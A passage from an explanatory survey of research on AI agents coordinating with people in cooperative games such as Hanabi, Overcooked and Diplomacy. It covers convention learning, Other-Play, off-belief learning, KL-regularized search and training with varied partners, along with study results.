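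Showing people what an agent has inferred doesn't seem to help much either. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), a person walked to one of several workstations while an agent tried to infer which one and bring the right tool. Among the 279 people analyzed, those who could see which stations the agent still considered possible took about as many steps and as much time as those who couldn't. The agent made its inferences the same way for everyone, so the experiment did not test whether the inferences themselves were useful.

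### When inference pays

A simple calculation shows why the results depend so much on the task. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that its partner is already doing a job. If both go, the agent wastes d steps. If neither goes, the job waits for w steps. Going costs p × d on average and leaving it costs (1 − p) × w, so the agent should leave the job when

p > w ÷ (d + w).

If the job would wait for 8 steps and a duplicated trip wastes 24, the agent should leave the job to its partner once p exceeds 25%. If a duplicated trip wastes only 2 steps, p has to exceed 80%. Even weak evidence of the partner's intention can therefore save a long walk in a large kitchen, while in a small one the agent loses little by going anyway.

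Inferring a partner's intentions is also more useful when roles are fluid. If only one cook can reach the stove, it's already clear who will cook. When either cook could do the next job, the partner's movements may be the only clue to who will do it. But movements help only if they distinguish one intention from another. In the burger kitchen, picking up bread didn't reveal which burger a person was making, since all three kinds needed it.

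An agent has less need to infer what its partner wants if the partner can easily say it, but that is often hard in a fast game. In the burger study, most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and many said that messages added to their workload. The group in which neither the person nor the agent could send messages scored highest. People mostly watched what the agent did, so its movements also had to make sense to them.

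## Conventions and implied meaning in Hanabi

Suppose your partner in Hanabi points to one of your cards and says "green". The hint literally means that this card is green and the rest of your hand is not. But your partner could have given a different hint, or none, so you can also ask why they chose this one. If the two of you name a card's colour only when the card is playable, you can play the green card without knowing its rank.

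*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and calls the colour "grounded" information because the rules guarantee it. The meaning "ready to play" comes from a convention, a shared pattern of play that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Conventions can build on one another. Once "green" means "play this card", a player who does something else first may be signalling that another card is more urgent.

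### Choosing a hint for the action it should cause

As mentioned earlier, even beginners look for a purpose in a hint. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, built an agent around this habit. It chooses a hint in three steps:

1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each card: play it if it fits now, discard it if it is useless, possibly discard it if there is a spare copy, and otherwise keep it.
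2. For every possible hint, it predicts what the person would do. It assumes that people play a card the hint points to if, as far as they know, the card could fit, and otherwise discard it if it could be expendable.
3. It rejects any hint that would make the person play the wrong card or throw away one they need. It gives the remaining hints 3 points for each useful play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding a spare, and picks the hint with the most points.

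Suppose a person holds four red cards, none of which can be played yet. Naming red would give a lot of literal information, but the person would probably conclude that one of the four is playable, play one, and lose a life. The intentional agent rejects this hint. The baseline agent in the study sometimes gives hints just to increase its partner's knowledge.

A third agent, the "full" version, also applies the rule in step 2 to the hints it receives. In simulations, two full agents averaged 17.1 points, compared with 12.8 for two baseline agents and 12.6 for two intentional ones. The intentional agents gave hints that a partner could understand only by inferring their purpose, but played a card only when they were certain it would fit. A full agent paired with a baseline agent averaged just 6.9 because it inferred purposes behind hints that had none.

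Eger and colleagues then had 224 people, most of them keen board gamers, each play a first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random. People scored significantly higher with the intentional agent than with the baseline. Scores with the full agent fell between the two, and its lead over the baseline was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Over all 1,211 games, including those people chose to play afterwards, the full agent's lead over the baseline was clear, and its scores were no longer distinguishable from the intentional agent's. Scores with the baseline fell as people gained experience, possibly because they came to expect hints to have a purpose. People also liked an agent more when they rated its play as more intentional.

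### Private codes and Other-Play

Self-play agents also learn hints with implied meanings, but these meanings are specific to each training run. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied Hanabi agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took this as "play your second card".

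Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without practising together. Other-Play pursues it by removing codes that depend on arbitrary labels. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable: if you swapped red and blue on every card, the game would be the same. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

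the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with the colours swapped round. In practice, each agent sees every training game through its own random recolouring. A code in which yellow means "discard your first card" then stops working, because the partner usually sees some other colour. In the earlier lever game, the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable in the same way. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that relabelling leaves alone, so Other-Play chooses it.

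The table shows average Hanabi scores for agents trained with and without Other-Play. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

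The extra task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, apparently because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about the cards, but combining the two gave the best results.

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These scores count the cards played even in games where they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had scored about 21 with agents of the same design from other training runs, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to people.

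Other-Play leaves some private codes in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that several incompatible policies can also score equally well under Other-Play, and that the method doesn't choose among them consistently. A tie-breaking rule would solve this, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

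Small differences between implementations of Other-Play seem to matter less. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built several implementations for another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from separate runs of the same one.

### Starting from literal meaning

Off-belief learning controls how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. At level 1, the agent chooses its moves as if a random player had taken all past actions and players like itself will take all future ones. A random player's choice of hint reveals almost nothing about the hidden cards, so the agent learns only the hint's literal content. It still has reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts they convey.

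Hu and colleagues (2021) show the effect in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can end the game and gain 1 point, switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet too. Bob can then stop and gain half a point, or guess the pet, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 when paired with themselves. Separate runs choose opposite codes about half the time, so agents from different runs score either 10 or −10. A level-1 agent in off-belief learning treats the light as meaningless and removes the barrier, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 points every time. A level-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy model, described earlier for guessing games, would end the game for 1 point because it expects Bob to act at random even after seeing the pet.

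At level 2, the agent assumes that a level-1 agent made the past moves. Level-1 agents tend to share useful facts, so a hint about a card suggests that the card matters. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, they may have seen a problem with it. A level-3 agent interprets moves as if a level-2 agent had made them, and so on. Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that, in games where players take turns, each level has a single solution once the level below is fixed, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

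The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where a team that loses all its lives gets zero. The last column shows the agents' scores when paired with an imitation model trained on human games.

| Agent | With itself | With separate runs | With the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
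| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Players can thus score nearly 21 points without any conventions. With the imitation model, most of the later improvement came at level 2, from assuming that the partner acted with some sensible purpose. However, the method cannot adapt to a particular partner, whereas people often develop new conventions during a game.

Scores also don't measure people's preferences. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, people preferred a rule-based agent to a learned one with similar scores, even though the learned agent's training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. This preference and the ratings that Eger and colleagues collected suggest that people care whether a partner's moves make sense to them. Training that rewards only points doesn't encourage an agent to make such moves unless they also raise the score.

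### Measuring what players read into a hint

Fukushima and colleagues looked for implied meaning in records of play. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. The convention gap is the average predicted chance of failure minus the actual failure rate.

In the worked example, hints have narrowed a player's card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Together, the partner's hand and the discard pile contain one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. The table lists the copies the player can't see.

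| Possible card | Unseen copies | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 of each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the literal risk of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many such plays and only 10% failed, the failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points below the literal risk.

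Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game and the cards in view, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the last condition. Simulated partners of this kind produced a gap of −0.01 points over about two million plays.

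The main results cover human pairs on the public Hanabi site hanab.live, people playing with Eger and colleagues' three agents, simulated pairs of rule-based agents, and off-belief learning agents playing with copies of themselves.

| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
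| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Human pairs took large literal risks, but their plays rarely failed. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people chose, so caution about the known odds can't explain their success. The higher levels of off-belief learning show the same pattern, taking larger literal risks than level 1 but failing less often.

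The result for rule-based pairs is less informative than it seems. About 82% of their plays involved cards that were certain to fit, and such plays always have a gap of zero, no matter how much the partner's hints reveal. The gap among their remaining plays was −3.5 points, largely because of one agent designed to play badly.

### The same people with different partners

The gap averaged +16.4 points for people with AI partners, but it was +24.1 with the full agent, +20.2 with the intentional agent and only +6.2 with the baseline. People chose cards of similar literal risk in all three cases, but their plays failed 14%, 18% and 34% of the time. The difference between agents also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different agents, so it wasn't just that better players had met better partners. Two of the 228 participants made more than half the plays,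 but leaving them out hardly changed the overall gap.

The baseline agent's choice of hints was a worse guide to what people should do than the other two agents' choices, even though its hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across a person's hand. Only 44% of the cards it pointed to were playable, compared with 57–59% for the others. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, they failed 31% of the time after a baseline hint and about 8% after a hint from either of the other agents.

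People also played as if they were relying on meanings that their AI partners had not intended. In human pairs, cards that no hint had pointed to had a literal risk of 69% but failed only 22% of the time. With AI partners, such cards had a literal risk of 72% and failed 84% of the time. The records don't show why people chose these cards, and some may have been guesses.

A positive gap shows that players did better than the literal information predicts, but other evidence is needed to show whether a shared convention was the reason. A gap can also appear when a partner simply prefers to point out playable cards, because a player can then benefit by always playing the hinted card. In the online games between people, a player might also have learned something from a chat message or from how long a partner took to move.

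### Hints that point to a different card

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, divided the plays by situation to find where people differ from off-belief learning agents, and found that much of the time they don't. When players acted immediately on a colour hint about the card, the gap was +40.9 points for people and +40.3 for level 5. The agents had learned much the same rule as in the green-card example, that a colour hint means "play this". This situation accounted for three-quarters of level 5's total gap.

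The main human advantage came when people played a different card from the one a hint had just pointed to. After a colour hint, the gap for these plays was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5, and after a rank hint it was +41.1 and +10.3. Such plays made up about 4% of human plays and 0.5% of level 5's. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about another card. These 193 plays had a literal risk of 70%, but fewer than 6% failed.

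The pattern matches a convention that players on the site call a finesse. Suppose the red stack is at 1 and a hint lets you work out that one of your cards is the red 3. You can't play it yet, so the hint seems pointless unless you also hold the red 2. By agreement, you assume the red 2 is in a certain position in your hand and play that card. Off-belief learning may be unable to discover this convention, because each level starts from how the level below would have used the hint, and level 1 uses hints only for their literal information. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as one interpretation and did not test it by changing the training method.

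People read more into certain hints than the agents did, but a larger gap did not mean better play. The human games averaged 18.5 points, while Level 5 averaged 24.2 when playing with itself.

Reading more into a hint than the partner meant can also lower the score. Level 5 averaged 19.3 points with level 1, while level 1 scored 21.1 with a copy of itself. Level 5 still treated level 1's colour hints as instructions to play, and these plays failed 13% of the time, compared with about 1% when the hints came from another level 5. Levels 2 to 5 worked together much better.

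Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the agents depend on particular conventions. When they stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, its score fell by 2 points, partly because the agents played many of those cards a turn later. When they blocked each of eight common types of play separately, the reductions in score added up to 0.8 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.8. The agents could often convey a meaning another way when one was blocked, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much a team needs the convention behind it.

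The human results come from an unusual group of players, the hanab.live community, which publishes and teaches the H-Group conventions, including the finesse. Casual players who had never studied these conventions would probably show a smaller gap. The pattern reappeared in 1,858 other games, with an overall gap of +27.6, so it doesn't depend on one sample of games. But those games came from the same community and had unusually high scores, so they don't show that most people play this way.

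### A benchmark with simulated people

Those 1,858 games come from AH2AC2, a challenge that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. It tests agents with human proxies, which are imitation models that stand in for people. The researchers trained the proxies on about 148,000 games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human-like policy. Imitation alone was too fragile. In three-player games, models trained only by imitation lost all their lives 66–76% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the finished proxies.

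Entrants can train their agents on 3,079 of the human games, including 1,221 with three players. Each agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. The table shows average scores on the leaderboard at its launch in June 2025.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
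| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation model improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation model | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning had the best two-player score even though it used no human games. More human data might change the ranking, since a best response to an imitation model trained on the full human dataset scored 22.59, close to the proxies' own score of 22.76. The plain imitation model predicted human moves in two-player games better than the other tested agents but had the lowest score, probably because it played poorly in situations that its few training games did not cover.

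DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Giving it a description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but it still scored zero in at least half of those games. It did better with three players and scored highest of the agents tested. But Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with it in each setting and had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare it with.

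The proxies are a useful but incomplete substitute for people. Their most likely move matched the human one 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, and they gave hints about as often as people do. But the researchers had not yet tested them with human partners. Fukushima and Puphal found that their imitation models of human play kept the common conventions but lost the distinctively human ones, such as hints that point to a different card. If the proxies have the same weakness, an agent could score well on the benchmark without being able to interpret a finesse correctly.

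Newer language models still have trouble agreeing on what a signal means. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the cat-and-dog game. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still switched on the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 decided that the light naturally meant "dog". More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

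A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the barrier consistently. But in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played, the same instruction made the models play too cautiously to develop one. In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures again came from conventions that only one partner followed. Often the model receiving a hint treated every hinted card as one to play eventually, while the model giving the hint followed no such rule.

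## Training agents to fit human play

An agent that takes every hint literally misses much of what people mean, and one that signals in a private code misleads them. Researchers have tried two ways of training agents to avoid both problems. Some give the agent records of human play and penalise it for playing too differently from the people in them. Others use no human data and have the agent practise with many different artificial partners, so that it is less likely to play badly with an unfamiliar person.

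### Why copying people is not enough

Imitation is the obvious way to fit human play, but models that imitate strong players tend to be weaker than the players themselves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern in chess. The Maia models of weak players seem to play better than those players when they choose their most probable moves, because different people make different mistakes and the most common move is often sound. This advantage disappears at higher ratings. From one rating level to the next, the models improve much less than the players do, and the model of players rated 1900 is clearly weaker than they are except in the fastest games. In Go, models trained to imitate master games have reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

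The likely reason is that strong players look ahead to choose their moves, and an imitation model has to predict those moves without looking ahead. The exception for fast games fits this explanation, because people with only seconds to move also rely on intuition.

An agent that trains with a weak imitation model, like Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent, may also come to expect blunders that people rarely make. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) add in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that the agent may discover odd moves that happen to make the model play slightly better but would only confuse a person.

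### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, improves on an imitation model without abandoning it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

Here τ is the imitation model, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a) ÷ τ(a)).

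The divergence is zero if the agent plays exactly as the imitation model does, and it grows as the agent shifts towards actions that people seldom choose. The number λ sets the price of each unit of divergence. If Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, the best compromise is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ).

This is the exponential rule from inverse planning, with 1/λ in place of β, multiplied by how often people choose the action.

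Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and people choose it 5% of the time, while another is worth 0.8 and people choose it 95% of the time. When λ is 0.1, the two weights are 0.05 × e¹⁰ and 0.95 × e⁸. Dividing both by e⁸ leaves about 0.37 and 0.95, so the agent plays the better action 28% of the time. That share falls to 6% when λ is 1 and rises to 74% when λ is 0.05.

At a λ of 0.1, copying people exactly would score 0.81 with no penalty. Always playing the better action would score 1.0, but a penalty of 0.30 would reduce that to 0.70. Playing the better action 28% of the time scores about 0.86 with a penalty of 0.03, which leaves about 0.83, the highest of the three.

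The result also depends on how much better the unusual action is. If it were worth 1.5 instead of 1.0, the agent would play it 98% of the time at the same λ. If both actions were worth the same, the agent would play each as often as people do. This is useful for an agent that has to share conventions with people, because it follows their habits when several ways of doing a job are equally good and departs from them when their usual choice is a serious mistake.

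In a game, an action's value depends on what the other players do, so piKL computes all the players' policies together. It simulates many rounds. In each round, every player shifts towards the actions that have done best so far, while a constant pull towards the imitation model limits the shift. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the average policies come close to an equilibrium, and that a smaller λ brings them closer.

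### Search that predicts people better

The tree search in programs such as AlphaZero already works roughly as if it had such a penalty, because it starts from a network's suggestions and departs from them only as it finds evidence that another move is better. The implicit penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the formula above doesn't hold exactly, but Jacob and colleagues found that the precise form made little difference. For chess they used Maia as the network, and for Go they trained one on about 73,000 professional games. Each search ran 50 simulated continuations per move. The table gives move-matching accuracy.

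| Model | No search | Search with the best setting | Search with the weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less accurate, but they used a standard engine's settings, which give less weight to the human model. When the human model is given more weight, search improves its predictions slightly, and more so for better players, who presumably calculate more themselves.

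Adding search improves accuracy only slightly but makes the model much stronger. Some settings predicted human moves better than the plain model did and also beat it more than 90% of the time in matches of 1,000 games. Jacob and colleagues did not test the models with search against people, so it isn't known whether Maia 1900 with search would play at the level of the people it imitates.

In Diplomacy without messages, an agent with λ set to 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model, and scored 1.4 times as much as that model against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, the agent predicted human orders better than one that searched with no penalty, and was slightly stronger. No setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone, whereas the best settings in chess and Go did. DORA, which learned without human data, predicted only 29% of human orders. An agent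 that started from human play and then improved by self-play predicted 38%, so starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it.

### Diplodocus

A single λ describes all players the same way, although some people play by habit and others calculate carefully. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a range of values, each standing for a type of player. A player with a high λ sticks closely to the imitation model, and one with a low λ mostly pursues the score. In the earlier example, the chance of the better action is 6% with a λ of 1, 28% with 0.1 and 74% with 0.05. If a player is equally likely to have any of these values, the overall chance is their average, 36%.

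The agent Diplodocus assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. It works out what a player with each value would do, then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so a λ that low leaves almost no penalty, and the agent plays close to the best response to its model of people. Its calculation accounts for the other players not knowing its λ. On the first turn, Diplodocus uses higher λ values for every player, including itself, to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

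Diplodocus also trained this way. It learned by self-play, but on every turn the calculation pulled the players towards the same fixed imitation model. Its score against human-like agents therefore rose during training while it still predicted human moves well. One version, Diplodocus-High, trained with types 0.1 and 0.01, and the other, Diplodocus-Low, with types 0.1 and 0.0001.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested both versions in the tournament described earlier, which had 200 games with 62 people. DORA and an agent trained as a best response to plain imitation also took part. The table ranks players by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the country each player was given.

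| Player | Elo rank | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best response to imitation | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than the best response to imitation. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Other evidence supports the range of types, though. In games among artificial agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29% and the best response to imitation scored 18%. The three experts who reviewed the tournament games all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all picked a version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

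Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that playing the best response to an imitation model works poorly because it assumes other players will make too many bad mistakes. Cicero, a later agent that also negotiates in words, chooses its orders by a similar method.

### Hanabi with beginners and experts

Hu and colleagues adapted piKL to Hanabi, using about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. Their imitation model averaged 19.7 points with a copy of itself, well above the 15.9 that people averaged in those games, because it always played its most probable move. The model still had the weaknesses of a practice partner described above, so they built their agent, piKL3, in three steps:

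1. They had the imitation model play 250,000 games with a search on top, using different values of λ to represent different levels of skill, and trained a new model on the results. It averaged about 22 points with itself.
2. They trained a best response to this stronger model, with a small penalty that favours human-like moves when the expected scores are close.
3. During play, piKL3 searches again but stays near its trained policy unless another move looks much better. This catches severe mistakes in situations that training did not cover.

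In the first test, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with piKL3, one with an agent trained as a plain best response to an imitation model, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. They didn't know which partner was which. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| People tested | With a human expert | With the best response to imitation | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
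| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The two agents did about equally well. Both averaged more than the human experts, though that lead is uncertain because the standard errors were about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Experts did very well with each other and badly with beginners, probably because they rely on conventions that beginners have never learned. The agents had learned from a broad mix of players, few of them experts, which may explain why most people did better with the agents than with experts, while experts did better with each other.

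In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and got a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the plain best response. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097 for points and 0.058 for perfect scores). Most of the benefit in Hanabi may therefore come from training with any reasonable model of people. The additions also required a lot of computation, since generating the games in step 1 took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

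### Practising with strangers

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to do without recorded games. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 self-play agents in each Overcooked kitchen and saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with these 96 partners.

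The 32 training runs produce different conventions, such as which way round to walk, and the three versions differ in skill. The partners no longer learn during the second stage, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The earlier versions mattered most. When Strouse and colleagues left them out, the average number of soups delivered with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and with an untrained partner from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well helped only when the earlier versions were missing. As with Gessler and colleagues' varied starts, the benefit may come from practice in situations that two good cooks would never create.

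Then 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation model, and people preferred it to the others. It was less likely to get stuck behind people. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

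Training with varied partners beat training with human data, but Strouse and colleagues built their imitation models from only five recorded games per kitchen, split between the practice partner and the test proxy. The comparison shows that varied partners can be more useful than a handful of human games, but not that they would be more useful than a large collection.

### Partners with tastes of their own

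All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play try to earn the game's official reward, even if some do it badly. People may want something else, like the person in the earlier example who would rather cook tomatoes than the quicker onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* therefore gives some practice partners a hidden reward. A partner might, for example, gain points for each tomato it puts in a pot and nothing for serving soup.

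The researchers list events that a cook might care about, such as picking up an onion or delivering an order, and give each a random number of points. Two agents then train together, one to maximize these hidden points and the other to maximize the real score. The researchers then drop partners that behave too much alike, add ordinary score-seeking ones, and train the final agent with the whole group.

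The method helps most when the partner has strong preferences. In a kitchen where the tomatoes are far away, its agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, while a Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 16. With human proxies from Carroll and colleagues' study, the gap was much smaller, and another method that trains with varied partners did about as well as the new one.

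Sixty volunteers also took part, divided among five kitchens. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much each one helped, then tried to score as many points as possible. They clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden rewards. In the scoring games, that agent did no better than the others in the two simplest kitchens, but in one with three pots and several recipes its teams averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the rest. It took soup from the middle pot far more often than the other agents did.

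Someone who knows the game has to write the list of events, and the list limits which preferences the agent can prepare for. The method's theory also applies only to people with fixed habits, but real partners adapt.

### Three studies from 2026

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, produce varied training partners by blocking parts of the game. They pick a situation at random, such as a cook standing in a certain square, and train partners that lose points for coming near it. The partners have to find another way to do the job, which differs with the situation blocked. Blocking something essential, such as the place where cooks pick up plates, would produce useless partners, so the method estimates how much blocking each situation would lower the score and gradually stops blocking those that would lower it most. The final agent practises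 partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself.

In a simple game, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each go to a different corner, which they can do in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

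In Overcooked, 40 people played one-minute games with agents from each method. State-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per soup, and people rated their teamwork the smoothest. The comparison may favor state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment but used the official implementations of other methods. Such details can change scores a lot. In the hidden-reward paper, a version of Fictitious Co-Play retrained for longer in one kitchen scored over 90 with human proxies, while the best published result for any method had been about 55.

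Most of these agents have learned to play only in the kitchen they trained in. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained six partners on a stream of randomly generated kitchens and saved earlier versions of each partner. They then trained the final agent with all the partners and their saved versions, also in generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the state of the game one step later. Since that depends on what the partner does, the task pushes the agent to anticipate its partner.

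Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the standard kitchens. It scored highest even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained there specifically. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents that had trained in a single kitchen mostly failed.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training with varied partners can produce an agent that copes with anyone without being especially good with any of them. They first train a collection of teams, giving extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. A network then learns to recognise which of these teams the current play resembles, and the final agent earns a bonus when its play becomes more like that of the successful teams. Suppose the play seems equally likely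 to come from a team rated 0.9 and one rated 0.3, which gives an average of 0.6. If the agent's next moves raise the probability of the better team to 80%, the average rises to 0.78 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the increase.

The study had 30 participants, and 20 of them played in teams of two people and one agent. When paired with one person, the new agent clearly beat two strong rivals in one kitchen, where onions had to pass along a chain before reaching a pot. With two people, it clearly beat them in a different kitchen. Of the 12 comparisons, 4 were statistically significant. The game waited for everyone to choose an action before each step, which removes the time pressure of ordinary Overcooked. People still trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents.

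None of the three studies had people play with an agent trained on human games, so they don't show how the newest varied-partner methods compare with that approach.

### Human games or more practice partners?

Human data is plentiful for chess but scarce for most other tasks, and Hu and colleagues call the need for it the main limitation of their method. Training with varied partners requires no human data, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion time steps, or nearly 12 million games of the length they used. Researchers must also decide what should vary, either by listing events or by writing a program that generates kitchens.

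Varied training partners are less likely to cover people's habits by chance in a larger game. The evidence for training with them comes mostly from small kitchens that two players can see in full. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistic number of partners, and their method already struggled in the four-goal game, which has 24 possible conventions.

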